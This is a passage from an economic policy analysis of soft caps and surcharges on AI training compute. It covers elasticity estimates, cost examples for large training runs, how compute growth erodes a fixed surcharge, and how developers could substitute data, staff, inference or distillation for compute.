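Buying chips in advance can instead commit a developer to training more, as in Dixit's model. In the worked example for compute, a surcharge of 1 cut the firm's use from 100 units to 50. Suppose 0.7 of the ordinary price pays for the chips and 0.3 for running them. If the firm already owned enough chips for 100 units and had no other use for them, the next unit above its allowance would cost 1.3 instead of 2, and it would use about 77 units. To keep the firm within its allowance of 25, the surcharge would have to be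 3.7 instead of 3.

The difference disappears if the firm can earn 0.7 per unit, after running costs, by using the chips to serve customers, because training then means giving up that income. When chips are easy to move between uses, buying them is therefore a weaker signal to rivals, but a surcharge can be more effective. The same surcharge rate would also restrain developers more if the government announced it before they ordered their chips.

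Timing matters more in AI than it did for the importers, which sold in a single period. A developer that releases a better model a few months before its rival may win customers in the meantime, so compute this year may be worth far more to it than the same amount next year. Developers can also choose when to use their allowance. Miyagiwa and Ohno (2008) point out in *Quotas under dynamic Bertrand competition* that a factory's capacity limits its output at every moment, whereas an annual quota limits only the year's total. In their model, an exporter spreads its sales so that its quota lasts all year. A developer in a race might instead use its whole allowance in January and then pay to continue.

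Because of these differences, the importers' model can't be used to predict how much compute developers would use for training under a soft cap. If the cap covered inference, the model would imply that a surcharge could raise the price of AI services and lead customers to use them less, even if no company paid it. Raising the surcharge beyond some level would have no further effect.

### How a cap could raise developers' profits

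In the importers' example, both firms earn more when expanding late is expensive. The same can happen if the regulator sets the allowances. Suppose two AI companies face the same customers and costs as the importers, and each receives a fixed allowance for inference. The last column shows how much a unit above the allowance would have to cost to keep the companies within their allowances.

| Allowance per company | Price to customers | Profit per company | Cost per unit above the allowance |
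|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (no restraint) | 8 | 36 | 2 |
| 5.4 | 9.2 | 38.9 | 3.8 |
| 4.5 | 11 | 40.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 36 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 | 28 | 14 |

The companies earn more with any allowance between 3 and 6 units than with no cap. Without a cap, each keeps its price low to avoid losing customers to the other. The cap limits how many customers either can take, so both can charge customers more. With an allowance of 3, the companies sell half as much as they would without a cap and earn the same.

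Profits can rise even if the companies exceed the cap. With an allowance of 5 and a cost of 3 for each further unit, each company sells 5.67 units, pays a total surcharge of 0.67, and earns 37.1, up from 36 before. A tax at the same rate as the surcharge, charged from the first unit, would give the same price and sales but cut each company's profit to 32.1.

A limit on one firm can also help its rival. Miyagiwa and Ohno review a model by the economist Kala Krishna in which a foreign firm with an import quota competes on price with an unrestricted domestic firm. Even if the quota equals what the foreign firm already sells, both firms raise their prices and earn more. The domestic firm can charge more because the foreign firm can't take on the customers who would switch.

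For training, a soft cap can raise developers' profits by reducing what they spend on compute. In the gradual race, each developer keeps 25 after paying for its compute. If compute costs double beyond an allowance of 5 units, each still wins half the prize but spends only 20 on compute, so it keeps 30. Without the allowance, each would spend 25 and gain nothing from the scheme.

This gain depends on the developers being equally strong. In the baseball example, the rich team's profit fell because the tax reduced its lead. Cooperation between firms can also reverse the effect on prices. *Quotas and the Stability of Implicit Collusion* (1986) considers firms that keep prices high by threatening to compete harder against anyone who undercuts the others. A quota weakens a firm's threat because the firm can't sell much more. The firms may then have to accept a lower price.

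Higher profits could also bring in more developers, much as the saving under a tariff-rate quota kept more suppliers in the market in Hallren and Riker's model. Scoppola (2010), in *The liberalization of tariff rate quotas under oligopolistic competition*, found that adding rivals can increase imports more than cutting tariffs. With enough newcomers, total compute could rise even though each existing developer used less. A regulator could prevent this by dividing a fixed total among all developers, but the existing ones would then have a reason to lobby for rules that kept newcomers out.

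## How high the price above the cap would have to be

In the worked example, the firm stayed within a soft cap set at a quarter of its unconstrained use once compute above the cap cost four times the ordinary price. That multiple depended on the assumed price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which the firm's use falls when the price rises by 1 per cent.

Suppose ε is the same at every price. A firm that uses x0 units at the ordinary price then uses x0·m^(−ε) units at m times that price. The cap K holds if this quantity is no larger than K, so the lowest multiple that works is:

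m = (x0/K)^(1/ε)

The surcharge is m − 1 times the ordinary price. The table shows the multiple for three caps.

| Cap as a share of unconstrained use | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| One quarter | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| One tenth | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |

The worked example assumed an elasticity of 1. Halving the elasticity squares the price multiple, so a regulator that wants a deep cut needs to know the elasticity quite accurately.

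It also needs to know whether ε changes as the price rises. Suppose the demand curve is a straight line with an elasticity of 0.5 at the ordinary price. The firm then cuts its use to a quarter of the former level at 2.5 times the ordinary price, rather than the 16 times implied by a constant elasticity of 0.5. An elasticity estimated from small price changes can't show which case applies.

### What is known about the elasticity

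Nobody seems to have estimated ε for the compute that frontier developers use in training. The nearest estimates are for cloud computing and for tokens.

*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining, collects estimates of the elasticity for cloud computing. One study estimated it at 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013. A more recent one found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, and a third found about 0.5. Hull and Sattath point out that none of these studies measures demand for matrix multiplication, the operation that AI chips mainly perform.

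*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated the elasticity of demand for tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies often sell access to the same open-source model. It compared each company's daily token sales with the price it charged. Its preferred estimates are 1.08 and 1.11. But a customer who switches to a cheaper seller of the same model reduces the first seller's sales without using fewer tokens, so the elasticity for the whole market is smaller, at least in the short run. Over several years it could be larger, because firms take time to decide how much to use AI.

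*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) offers a rough theoretical check. It models a company with no competitors that chooses its model's size and how much data to train it on. A better model attracts more demand. In the default case, training spending rises at most in proportion to the number of operations a dollar buys. In the most generous case, it rises at most as the 1.86th power of that number. Total operations are spending multiplied by operations per dollar, so these limits correspond to elasticities of 2 and about 2.9.

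Those elasticities are too high for a surcharge on training, because cheaper compute in the model also makes inference cheaper, while the surcharge would not change the price of inference. If only the price of training changes and inference costs are negligible, the same equations give lower elasticities. In the generous case, quality grows as C^0.15, where C is training compute, and profit before training costs grows as the square of quality, or C^0.3. The value of another unit of compute then falls as C^(−0.7), so the elasticity ε is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. In the default case, ε is slightly above 1. Inference costs would lower both figures.

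The earlier model of a gradual race also has an elasticity of 1 if both developers face the same price, since each halves its compute when the price doubles. An elasticity of around 1 is therefore reasonable, but only as a working assumption. To hold a cap at a quarter of unconstrained use, the price multiple would have to be 16 if the elasticity is 0.5 and about 2.6 if it is 1.4.

The industry's growth is weak evidence about ε. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, an investor's article, argues that tenfold price cuts have led to more than tenfold increases in demand. But models also improved over the same period and more firms learned to use them, so demand would have grown even at constant prices. The article itself warns that its figures indicate a direction but don't measure elasticity.

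Developers may also need time to respond to a surcharge. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, makes it costly to expand computing capacity quickly. A developer that has already signed contracts for chips may likewise find it hard to cut back in the first year. *GATE* doesn't estimate what a developer would pay, because it assumes a single planner who invests for the benefit of consumers.

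### What one large run would cost

For example, a developer might plan a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, with an allowance of 10^26 FLOP and a surcharge of three times the ordinary price on compute above it. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the run would take about 350 million chip-hours, or nearly five months on 100,000 chips.

The cost depends heavily on how the developer gets its chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. IntuitionLabs found list prices of $3.99 at two cloud providers in October 2026, and $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time at Amazon. The average on Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, was $2.73 in November.

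| Price per H100-hour | FLOP per dollar | Ordinary cost of the run | Surcharge on the 4 × 10^26 FLOP above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (contract, October 2025) | 8.5 × 10^17 | $0.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| $2.35 (contract, March 2026) | 6.1 × 10^17 | $0.8 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $2.73 (marketplace, November 2026) | 5.3 × 10^17 | $0.9 billion | $2.3 billion |
| $3.99 (list price, October 2026) | 3.6 × 10^17 | $1.4 billion | $3.3 billion |
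| $5.97 (prepaid blocks, October 2026) | 2.4 × 10^17 | $2.1 billion | $5.0 billion |

A frontier developer buys in bulk and probably pays close to the contract price. It may also use newer chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median posted price for the newest generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though the chips and providers in the sample changed. Newer chips do more work per hour, so the price per operation has risen less, if at all.

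Because prices vary, the regulator has to decide which one counts as the "ordinary price". If it sets the surcharge at $7.05 an hour, three times the March contract price, a developer that normally pays $3.99 an hour for its chips would pay only 2.8 times that in total above the cap.

Frontier developers could afford the surcharge on this run. Wing VC gives a reported annual run rate (recent sales projected over a full year) of over $40 billion for OpenAI in August 2026 and a company-stated $47 billion for Anthropic. Neither figure is audited. A $2 billion surcharge would be 4 to 5 per cent of these amounts, compared with more than half of OpenAI's 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion. Developers that belong to large cloud companies have even more to draw on. Axios' *AI's compute wars* puts those companies' expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion.

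Exceeding the cap would cost much more if it covered all R&D compute. Calero uses a rough estimate that final runs take only about a tenth of that compute. On that estimate, a developer whose final run costs $0.8 billion would spend about $8 billion on R&D compute in total. If its allowance covered a fifth of its use and the surcharge rate were the same, keeping its use unchanged would cost it almost $20 billion more, or about 40 per cent of Anthropic's run rate.

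If a developer can adjust the size of its run freely and ε is 1, it would choose to train with 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP and pay a surcharge of only about $0.1 billion. A multiple of 5 would keep it at the cap.

Suppose instead that only the full run would produce a model worth releasing, so the developer must either stay at 10^26 FLOP or go to 5 × 10^26. At the March contract price, the extra compute costs $2.6 billion including the surcharge. Its value to the developer is the sum of the marginal values of each unit between the two sizes. That sum is about $1.3 billion with an elasticity of 1, so the developer stays at the cap, but about $3.3 billion with an elasticity of 0.5, so the developer pays to exceed it.

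The larger run has to earn at least $2.6 billion more over the life of the model. If serving customers costs half of the extra revenue, the developer would need about $5.2 billion in extra sales, or 11 per cent of Anthropic's annual run rate. Without the surcharge, the developer would need only about $1.3 billion.

### What makes extra compute worth more or less

Extra training improves a model by less and less. *Will we run out of data?* (2022), a paper on the supply of training text, uses the approximation that a model's prediction error falls as C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. Using five times as much compute reduces the error by about 21 per cent. According to the paper's calculations, further training would keep raising profits only if demand for inference rose at least as steeply as the seventh power of model quality. If it did, each unit of compute would be worth at least as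 much as the one before, and the developer would stop only when it ran out of money, chips or data.

It is unclear how much customers will pay for the best model. Evans notes in *Ways to think about token pricing* that some uses already work well with a small, old model while others benefit from the most expensive one, and leaves open how many customers will pay for a frontier model. On OpenRouter in December 2025, even the model at the 90th percentile of use scored about 0.6 on an index of intelligence, while the best available model scored over 0.7. Demirer and colleagues also found that a model one point better on the 100-point version of this index cost about 4 per cent more. If that relationship held for a single developer, a model about three points better would bring in the extra 11 per cent from the same amount of use. It may not hold, because the comparison is between different companies'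 models.

A lead also doesn't last long. The top model on OpenRouter usually held its position for only a few months, and none of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. Short leads limit what a developer can earn from any one run, but they make skipping a run dangerous.

New models partly replace a developer's own older ones. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while leading rivals lost little. When this happens, the developer gains much less revenue than the new model brings in. But if a rival is about to release a better model, the developer may still need the new one to keep its customers.

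Fortune (2026) reports that tokens are starting to sell more like a commodity, with customers treating different models as interchangeable. If that continues, a lead over competitors will be worth less, and a lower surcharge will be enough to keep developers under the cap. But customers might pay far more for a model that could do work no other model could. A developer or government that expects a decisive strategic advantage may also care little about token sales.

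Current spending on training doesn't settle how much developers value a lead. Hao and Merrill argue that training expenditure is growing fivefold a year, faster than the limit of about 4.1-fold that profit justifies in their default case. If that were right, developers might be paying for something beyond ordinary profit. But the fivefold figure appears to measure growth in operations, while the limit applies to dollars. Since a dollar buys about 1.37 times as many operations each year, spending would be growing only about 3.6-fold, within the limit.

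Limited finance makes developers cautious. They have to order chips before they know how many customers they will have, and Axios quotes Dario Amodei saying there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too many. Lenders may become cautious too. According to Fortune, Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion in bonds vulnerable if token prices are lower than expected. Specialised cloud companies sold these bonds to build data centres before finding tenants.

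A cap can be harder to hold when a developer is short of money, because a developer with more good uses for compute than it can afford keeps buying until its money runs out. Suppose such a developer has 100 to spend. At a price of 1, it buys 100 units. With an allowance of 25 and a price of 4 above it, it spends 25 on the allowance and 75 on extra compute, for a total of about 44 units. If the price above the allowance is 16, it still uses about 30. The firm in the worked example also spent 100 at a price of 1, but it stopped at 25 units under the cap because further units weren't worth 4 each.

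Chips used for training can't serve customers at the same time, which lowers what a developer will pay to exceed the cap. Suppose another chip-hour of training at the cap is worth $9.40, four times the March contract price of $2.35. If the developer can rent a chip at that price, the surcharge must be at least $7.05 per chip-hour to deter the extra training. If it already has the chip and could earn $6 an hour from customers after running costs, a surcharge of $3.40 is enough.

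The income a chip can earn from serving customers varies over the day. Axios reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, and that its paying customers have run into usage limits because capacity is short. At night a chip might earn almost nothing, so the developer would accept a much higher surcharge. A single rate would therefore have to be high enough for the quiet hours.

### Who bears the surcharge

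A developer that pays the surcharge doesn't necessarily bear all of its cost. If developers buy fewer chips, sellers may have to lower their prices. *A Novel IaaS Tax Model as Leverage Towards Green Cloud Computing* (2025), a study of taxes on rented computing, applies the standard rule that whichever side responds less to price bears more of the tax. For a small tax on every unit, buyers bear a share of

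η / (η + ε)

where η is the elasticity of supply. If the number of chips is fixed, η is zero and sellers bear the whole tax.

Chips are scarce enough for this to matter. The investor Tomasz Tunguz quotes a statement in which Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expected the company to lack the capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably in 2027. But if a surcharge applied only to frontier training, other buyers could take the chips that developers gave up, so chip prices would fall less than under a tax on all buyers.

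Suppose there are 100 chips. Frontier training uses 50 at a price of 1, everyone else uses the other 50, and both groups' demand has an elasticity of 1. A regulator wants to cut training to 25 chips, at which point another chip is worth 2 to the developers. Everyone else will use the 25 spare chips only if the price of chips falls to about 0.67. The surcharge therefore has to be about 1.33, compared with 1 if the price had stayed the same, and sellers lose a third of their revenue. If frontier training used only 10 of the 100 chips and the regulator cut it to 5, the price would fall by about 5 per cent and the surcharge would have to be about 1.05.

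The price of chips may not fall if there is a queue for them, because waiting buyers could take the spare chips at the existing price. SemiAnalysis reports that chips for rent on demand were sold out in early 2026, and that customers who had them kept them despite price rises. A queue also means chips are worth more to developers than the ordinary price, so a multiple based on that price may be too low.

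In the longer run, sellers can respond to lower prices by producing fewer chips. Prices then recover, and more of the surcharge falls on developers.

### How growth erodes a fixed surcharge

Demand for training compute grows so fast that even a high surcharge soon loses its hold. Let g be the factor by which a developer's unconstrained use grows each year, and suppose the regulator sets the cap at today's use. After t years, the multiple needed to hold the cap is g^(t/ε). A fixed multiple m therefore works for

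t = ε · ln(m) / ln(g)

years. With an elasticity of 1, a multiple of 4 and the fivefold yearly growth that Hao and Merrill take from Epoch AI, this is about ten months. An elasticity of 0.5 halves the period to about five months, and an elasticity of 2 doubles it to about 21. To hold the cap for two years with an elasticity of 1, the multiple would have to be 25 from the start.

The surcharge still reduces developers' compute use after the cap stops holding. With an elasticity of 1 and a multiple of 4, at any date they use a quarter of what they would have used without the surcharge. Their use then grows fivefold a year again but stays about ten months behind, so a fixed surcharge causes a single delay without lowering the growth rate.

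The ten-month estimate is for a surcharge set at a fixed multiple of the current price. If the regulator instead fixed the surcharge in dollars per FLOP, the cap would hold for about a year with the other assumptions unchanged, because better chips would lower the ordinary price but not the surcharge.

The gain is small because most of the growth in training compute came from larger budgets rather than cheaper chips, and a fixed charge per FLOP doesn't keep up with larger budgets. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) reports that training compute quadrupled each year over the previous decade, as chip efficiency doubled every two years and spending on compute almost tripled every year.

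### Adjusting the surcharge and the cap

A regulator can respond to growth by raising the surcharge, the cap or both. The table compares these options, assuming an elasticity of 1 and fivefold yearly growth. Use and the cap are in multiples of today's use, and the cap starts at 1.

| Rule | Price multiple after 1 year | Price multiple after 2 years | Use after 1 year | Use after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
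| No scheme | 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Fixed cap, fixed multiple | 4 | 4 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Cap doubles yearly, fixed multiple | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6.25 |
| Fixed cap, multiple rises to hold it | 5 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Cap doubles yearly, multiple rises to hold it | 2.5 | 6.25 | 2 | 4 |

If only the cap is raised, developers stay within it for about 18 months instead of ten, but they never use less compute than they would under the lower cap. They use more in the first year, and after two years they exceed the cap under both rules and use the same amount.

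Of these changes, only raising the surcharge strengthens the restraint. To hold a fixed cap, the multiple has to grow fivefold every year if ε is 1, and 25-fold if ε is 0.5. After two or three years, there would be little practical difference between the surcharge and a hard cap. Legislators might also refuse to let the rate rise that far, and developers that expected this might keep ordering chips.

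The required rate is more plausible if the cap rises too. If a regulator wants compute use to grow by a factor of h each year instead of g, the price multiple has to grow by a factor of (g/h)^(1/ε) each year, where ε is the elasticity. If g is 5 and the regulator lets use double each year, the multiple has to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year with an elasticity of 1, and 6.25 with an elasticity of 0.5.

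A regulator would need to revise these schedules because they all depend on forecasts of g and ε. Annual reviews would probably be too infrequent, since unconstrained use could grow fivefold between them. Between quarterly reviews, it would grow by about 50 per cent. To last until the next quarterly review, the multiple set at each one would need to be 1.5 times the multiple required at that time if ε is 1, and about 2.2 times if ε is 0.5.

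Reviews would also provide the first direct evidence on ε. Suppose developers above the cap would have increased their compute use fivefold over a year, but the regulator doubles the multiple and they increase it only 3.5-fold. The elasticity is then about 0.5. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the assumption of fivefold growth. Developers that understood the method could also delay a run to look more responsive, hoping for a lower rate.

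Calero suggests making some changes automatic, because official decisions take too long. A restriction could tighten once an indicator, such as the share of a company's compute used to run AI for its own research, passed a set threshold. Alternatively, the government could publish a schedule for tightening or loosening the restriction, which would apply unless officials overrode it. Developers could plan around a schedule more easily, but they could bring large runs forward to avoid the next tightening. A rule tied to an indicator would respond better to surprises, provided the indicator moved early enough.

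He also sees a case for starting with weak restrictions, which might be easier to pass into law, and tightening them as evidence accumulates. The opposing argument is that a government with the power to slow AI may use that power when other tools would work better.

A hard limit above the taxed range, as in Calero's layered proposal, would protect against a serious error in estimating ε. With a fixed cap at today's use and a fixed multiple of 4, developers with an elasticity of 0.5 would use 2.5 times today's compute after one year and 12.5 times after two. A hard limit at twice today's use would hold them to that level in both years.

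## Whether developers would turn to inputs the cap leaves free

Even if a surcharge keeps training compute at the cap, it can slow progress in AI capabilities by much less than it cuts compute. Developers could spend more on researchers, experiments and data, run their models for longer on each task, or train on the output of someone else's model. How much this would help depends on how well these inputs can replace training compute.

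The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms replace one input with another. If compute becomes m times as expensive and other prices stay the same, a firm that minimises its costs multiplies its ratio of other inputs to compute by m^σ. A fourfold rise in the price of training compute therefore doubles that ratio if σ is 0.5 and multiplies it by 16 if σ is 2.

Suppose a developer makes progress using compute and one other input, such as researchers' time. It starts with one unit of each at a price of 1, and both are equally productive. As in the worked example, each doubling of progress halves the value of the next unit of progress. The table shows what happens if a soft cap cuts the developer's compute to a quarter of a unit.

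| σ | Price multiple that holds the cap | Use of the other input | Progress | Other input that would restore progress to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 0.59 | 0.35 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.25 |

So the more easily developers can replace compute with other inputs, the lower the surcharge needed to keep them under the cap, and the less the cap slows their progress.

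If σ is below 1, compute remains a bottleneck. With a σ of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers couldn't raise progress above half its former level. If σ is above 1, enough of the other input can make up for any shortage of compute.

### Compute and research staff

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for research compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, so they could estimate σ from the increase in compute per employee.

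Their baseline specification treats research compute like any other input and gives a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and staff good substitutes. Their second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and counts these experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. This gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, extra staff would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

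The results differ because models grew so quickly that a single experiment near the frontier became more expensive relative to wages, even as a unit of compute became cheaper. Companies bought so much more compute that it took a larger share of their costs, which looks like substitution of compute for staff. But they also spent a growing share on experiments despite the rising price of each one, as if staff couldn't replace them.

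The data can't show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The baseline has a problem too, because adding training compute to the regression changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline were right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute only as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labour and training compute.

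Under the second specification, if a cap cuts research compute and final runs by the same factor, developers can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, because each experiment needs less compute by that factor too. A cap on final runs alone would let them run more. But some ideas may not work at the smaller scale. Calero thinks, for example, that nobody could have made reasoning models work at the scale of GPT-2, however much research compute they had.

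AI systems may also become able to do a researcher's job, and a developer could then add research labor by using compute to run more copies. If σ is above 1, a cap that exempts this internal inference could do little to slow research.

### Experiments and new algorithms

Calero takes the estimate that final training runs use only about a tenth of R&D compute from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year.

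The reports put OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of actual research spending and $5 billion for R&D in total. It then estimated the cost of each final training run. For GPT-4.5 it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million.

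Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. Using stock market filings, they estimated 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. Final runs' share of operations is probably higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. If final runs use chips at 40 per cent of full speed and other R&D uses them at 20 per cent, final runs that take a tenth of the spending perform about 18 per cent of the operations.

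OpenAI has already improved its models without a larger final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A cap on single runs set at GPT-4.5's level would not have affected GPT-5.

A cap on all R&D compute would restrict experiments as well, but many useful experiments have been small. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett found the original paper, added up the operations in its experiments where possible, and recorded the speed of the hardware. Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have fitted under various caps.

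About half of the innovations would have fitted under a cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half would have fitted under a limit of eight H100s. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in modern language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at full speed could do in 11 hours. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any operations, often because they made the same calculations run more efficiently, though some of these needed many chips for testing.

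The published experiments leave out failed attempts, earlier work and later tests at larger scale, so the true requirements were probably higher. Barnett also couldn't include the private methods of companies such as OpenAI, and left out post-training. But researchers with less compute might have used it more carefully or run their chips for longer.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but that may not hold for long. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations to develop, the number grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation in this group will need 10^24 FLOP in 2028, as much as MIRI's draft treaty would allow for an entire training run.

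### How fast better software makes up for a cap

A capped developer gradually regains what it lost as algorithms and data improve, but estimates of how quickly this happens vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a 2- to 6-fold improvement a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50.

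MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6-fold progress a year if data and model size stay fixed. The table's last column shows how long a developer would need to make up for a fourfold cut in compute.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Time to make up for the cut |
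|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 35 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 9 to 24 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 7 months |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 60-fold | 4 months |

The estimates partly measure different things. Gundlach holds data fixed, while MIRI counts anything that lets a later model match an earlier one with less compute. The underlying data are also poor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found yearly improvements between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but it describes this method as quite unreliable.

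All these recovery times assume software would keep improving at the same rate under a cap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most innovations made less than a twofold difference.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The transformer took little compute to discover, but its advantage grows with the amount of compute used.

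Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the largest models of 2023 and attributed 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could explain (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose benefits depend on scale. These were the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. If they are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new algorithms came from using more compute on a few old ones. A cap that stopped compute from growing would then also stop those gains, and recovery would take longer than most of the table suggests.

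The extrapolation is bold because, as Epoch AI points out, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusion concerns models trained with up to 10^23. The experiments also left out post-training and improvements in data. In a February 2026 essay, Epoch AI adds that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

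### More inference, better data and other people's models

A developer can let an existing model compute for longer on each task instead of training a better one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this can improve the model's output. Running models for longer is also becoming much cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* page reported that capacity for agentic inference, in which AI systems carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

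Training costs the same however often people use the model, whereas a developer pays for extra inference on every task. Suppose a cap prevents a $1 billion training run, but the developer can get the same performance from a weaker model by spending 10 cents on each task instead of 1 cent. The extra inference then costs less than the training run would have for up to about 11 billion tasks. Paying the extra 9 cents per task might be too expensive for a popular chatbot but affordable for a company's own research. A cap on training alone could therefore hold back consumer products more than the AI research that a regulator most wants to slow.

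Developers can also buy better data. Epoch AI's essay suggests that most recent software progress may have come from data, and that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on it, including on simulated tasks for training models. People can write data without using compute, so no compute cap covers it. Generating synthetic data does use compute, but a cap on single training runs might not count it.

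A third possibility is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that this can cut the compute needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold. The savings are larger for narrow skills. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 97.3 per cent on a mathematics test, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 92.8. On a test of advanced science questions, however, the smaller model scored 49.1 per cent, against R1's 71.5.

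Distillation can't help developers pass the frontier if every model stays within the cap. Under a soft cap, however, one developer might pay the surcharge for a large run, and others might then train on the resulting model's output. They would gain part of the improvement without paying the surcharge, and the first developer's lead would be worth less. That developer would then be willing to pay less for the run, unless it could keep the model to itself or a few trusted customers. Aguirre's counting rule, which adds the stronger model's compute to the distilled model's total, would close this route if the regulator could detect the distillation.

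### Chinese developers under American chip controls

American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a real test of substitution. Chinese developers can't freely buy the best chips, but Epoch AI notes that they can smuggle them or rent them through the cloud. Epoch AI doesn't report prices for smuggled or rented chips, which would help show how much developers will pay to get past a limit.

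The developers have responded partly by using compute more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and guesses that OpenAI's comparable o1 took ten times as much. They have also learned from American models. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to distil it.

Some developers have moved to Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training. The food delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

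Switching to Chinese chips is difficult and expensive. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia gives some idea of the hardware cost. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the data centre cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, which works out to about $79,000 per H100 equivalent. It also draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, roughly twice the power per H100 that Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply.

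The site has only 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Nvidia's overall lead, the product of the two, would therefore fall only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold.

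The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, estimates that importing three million H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

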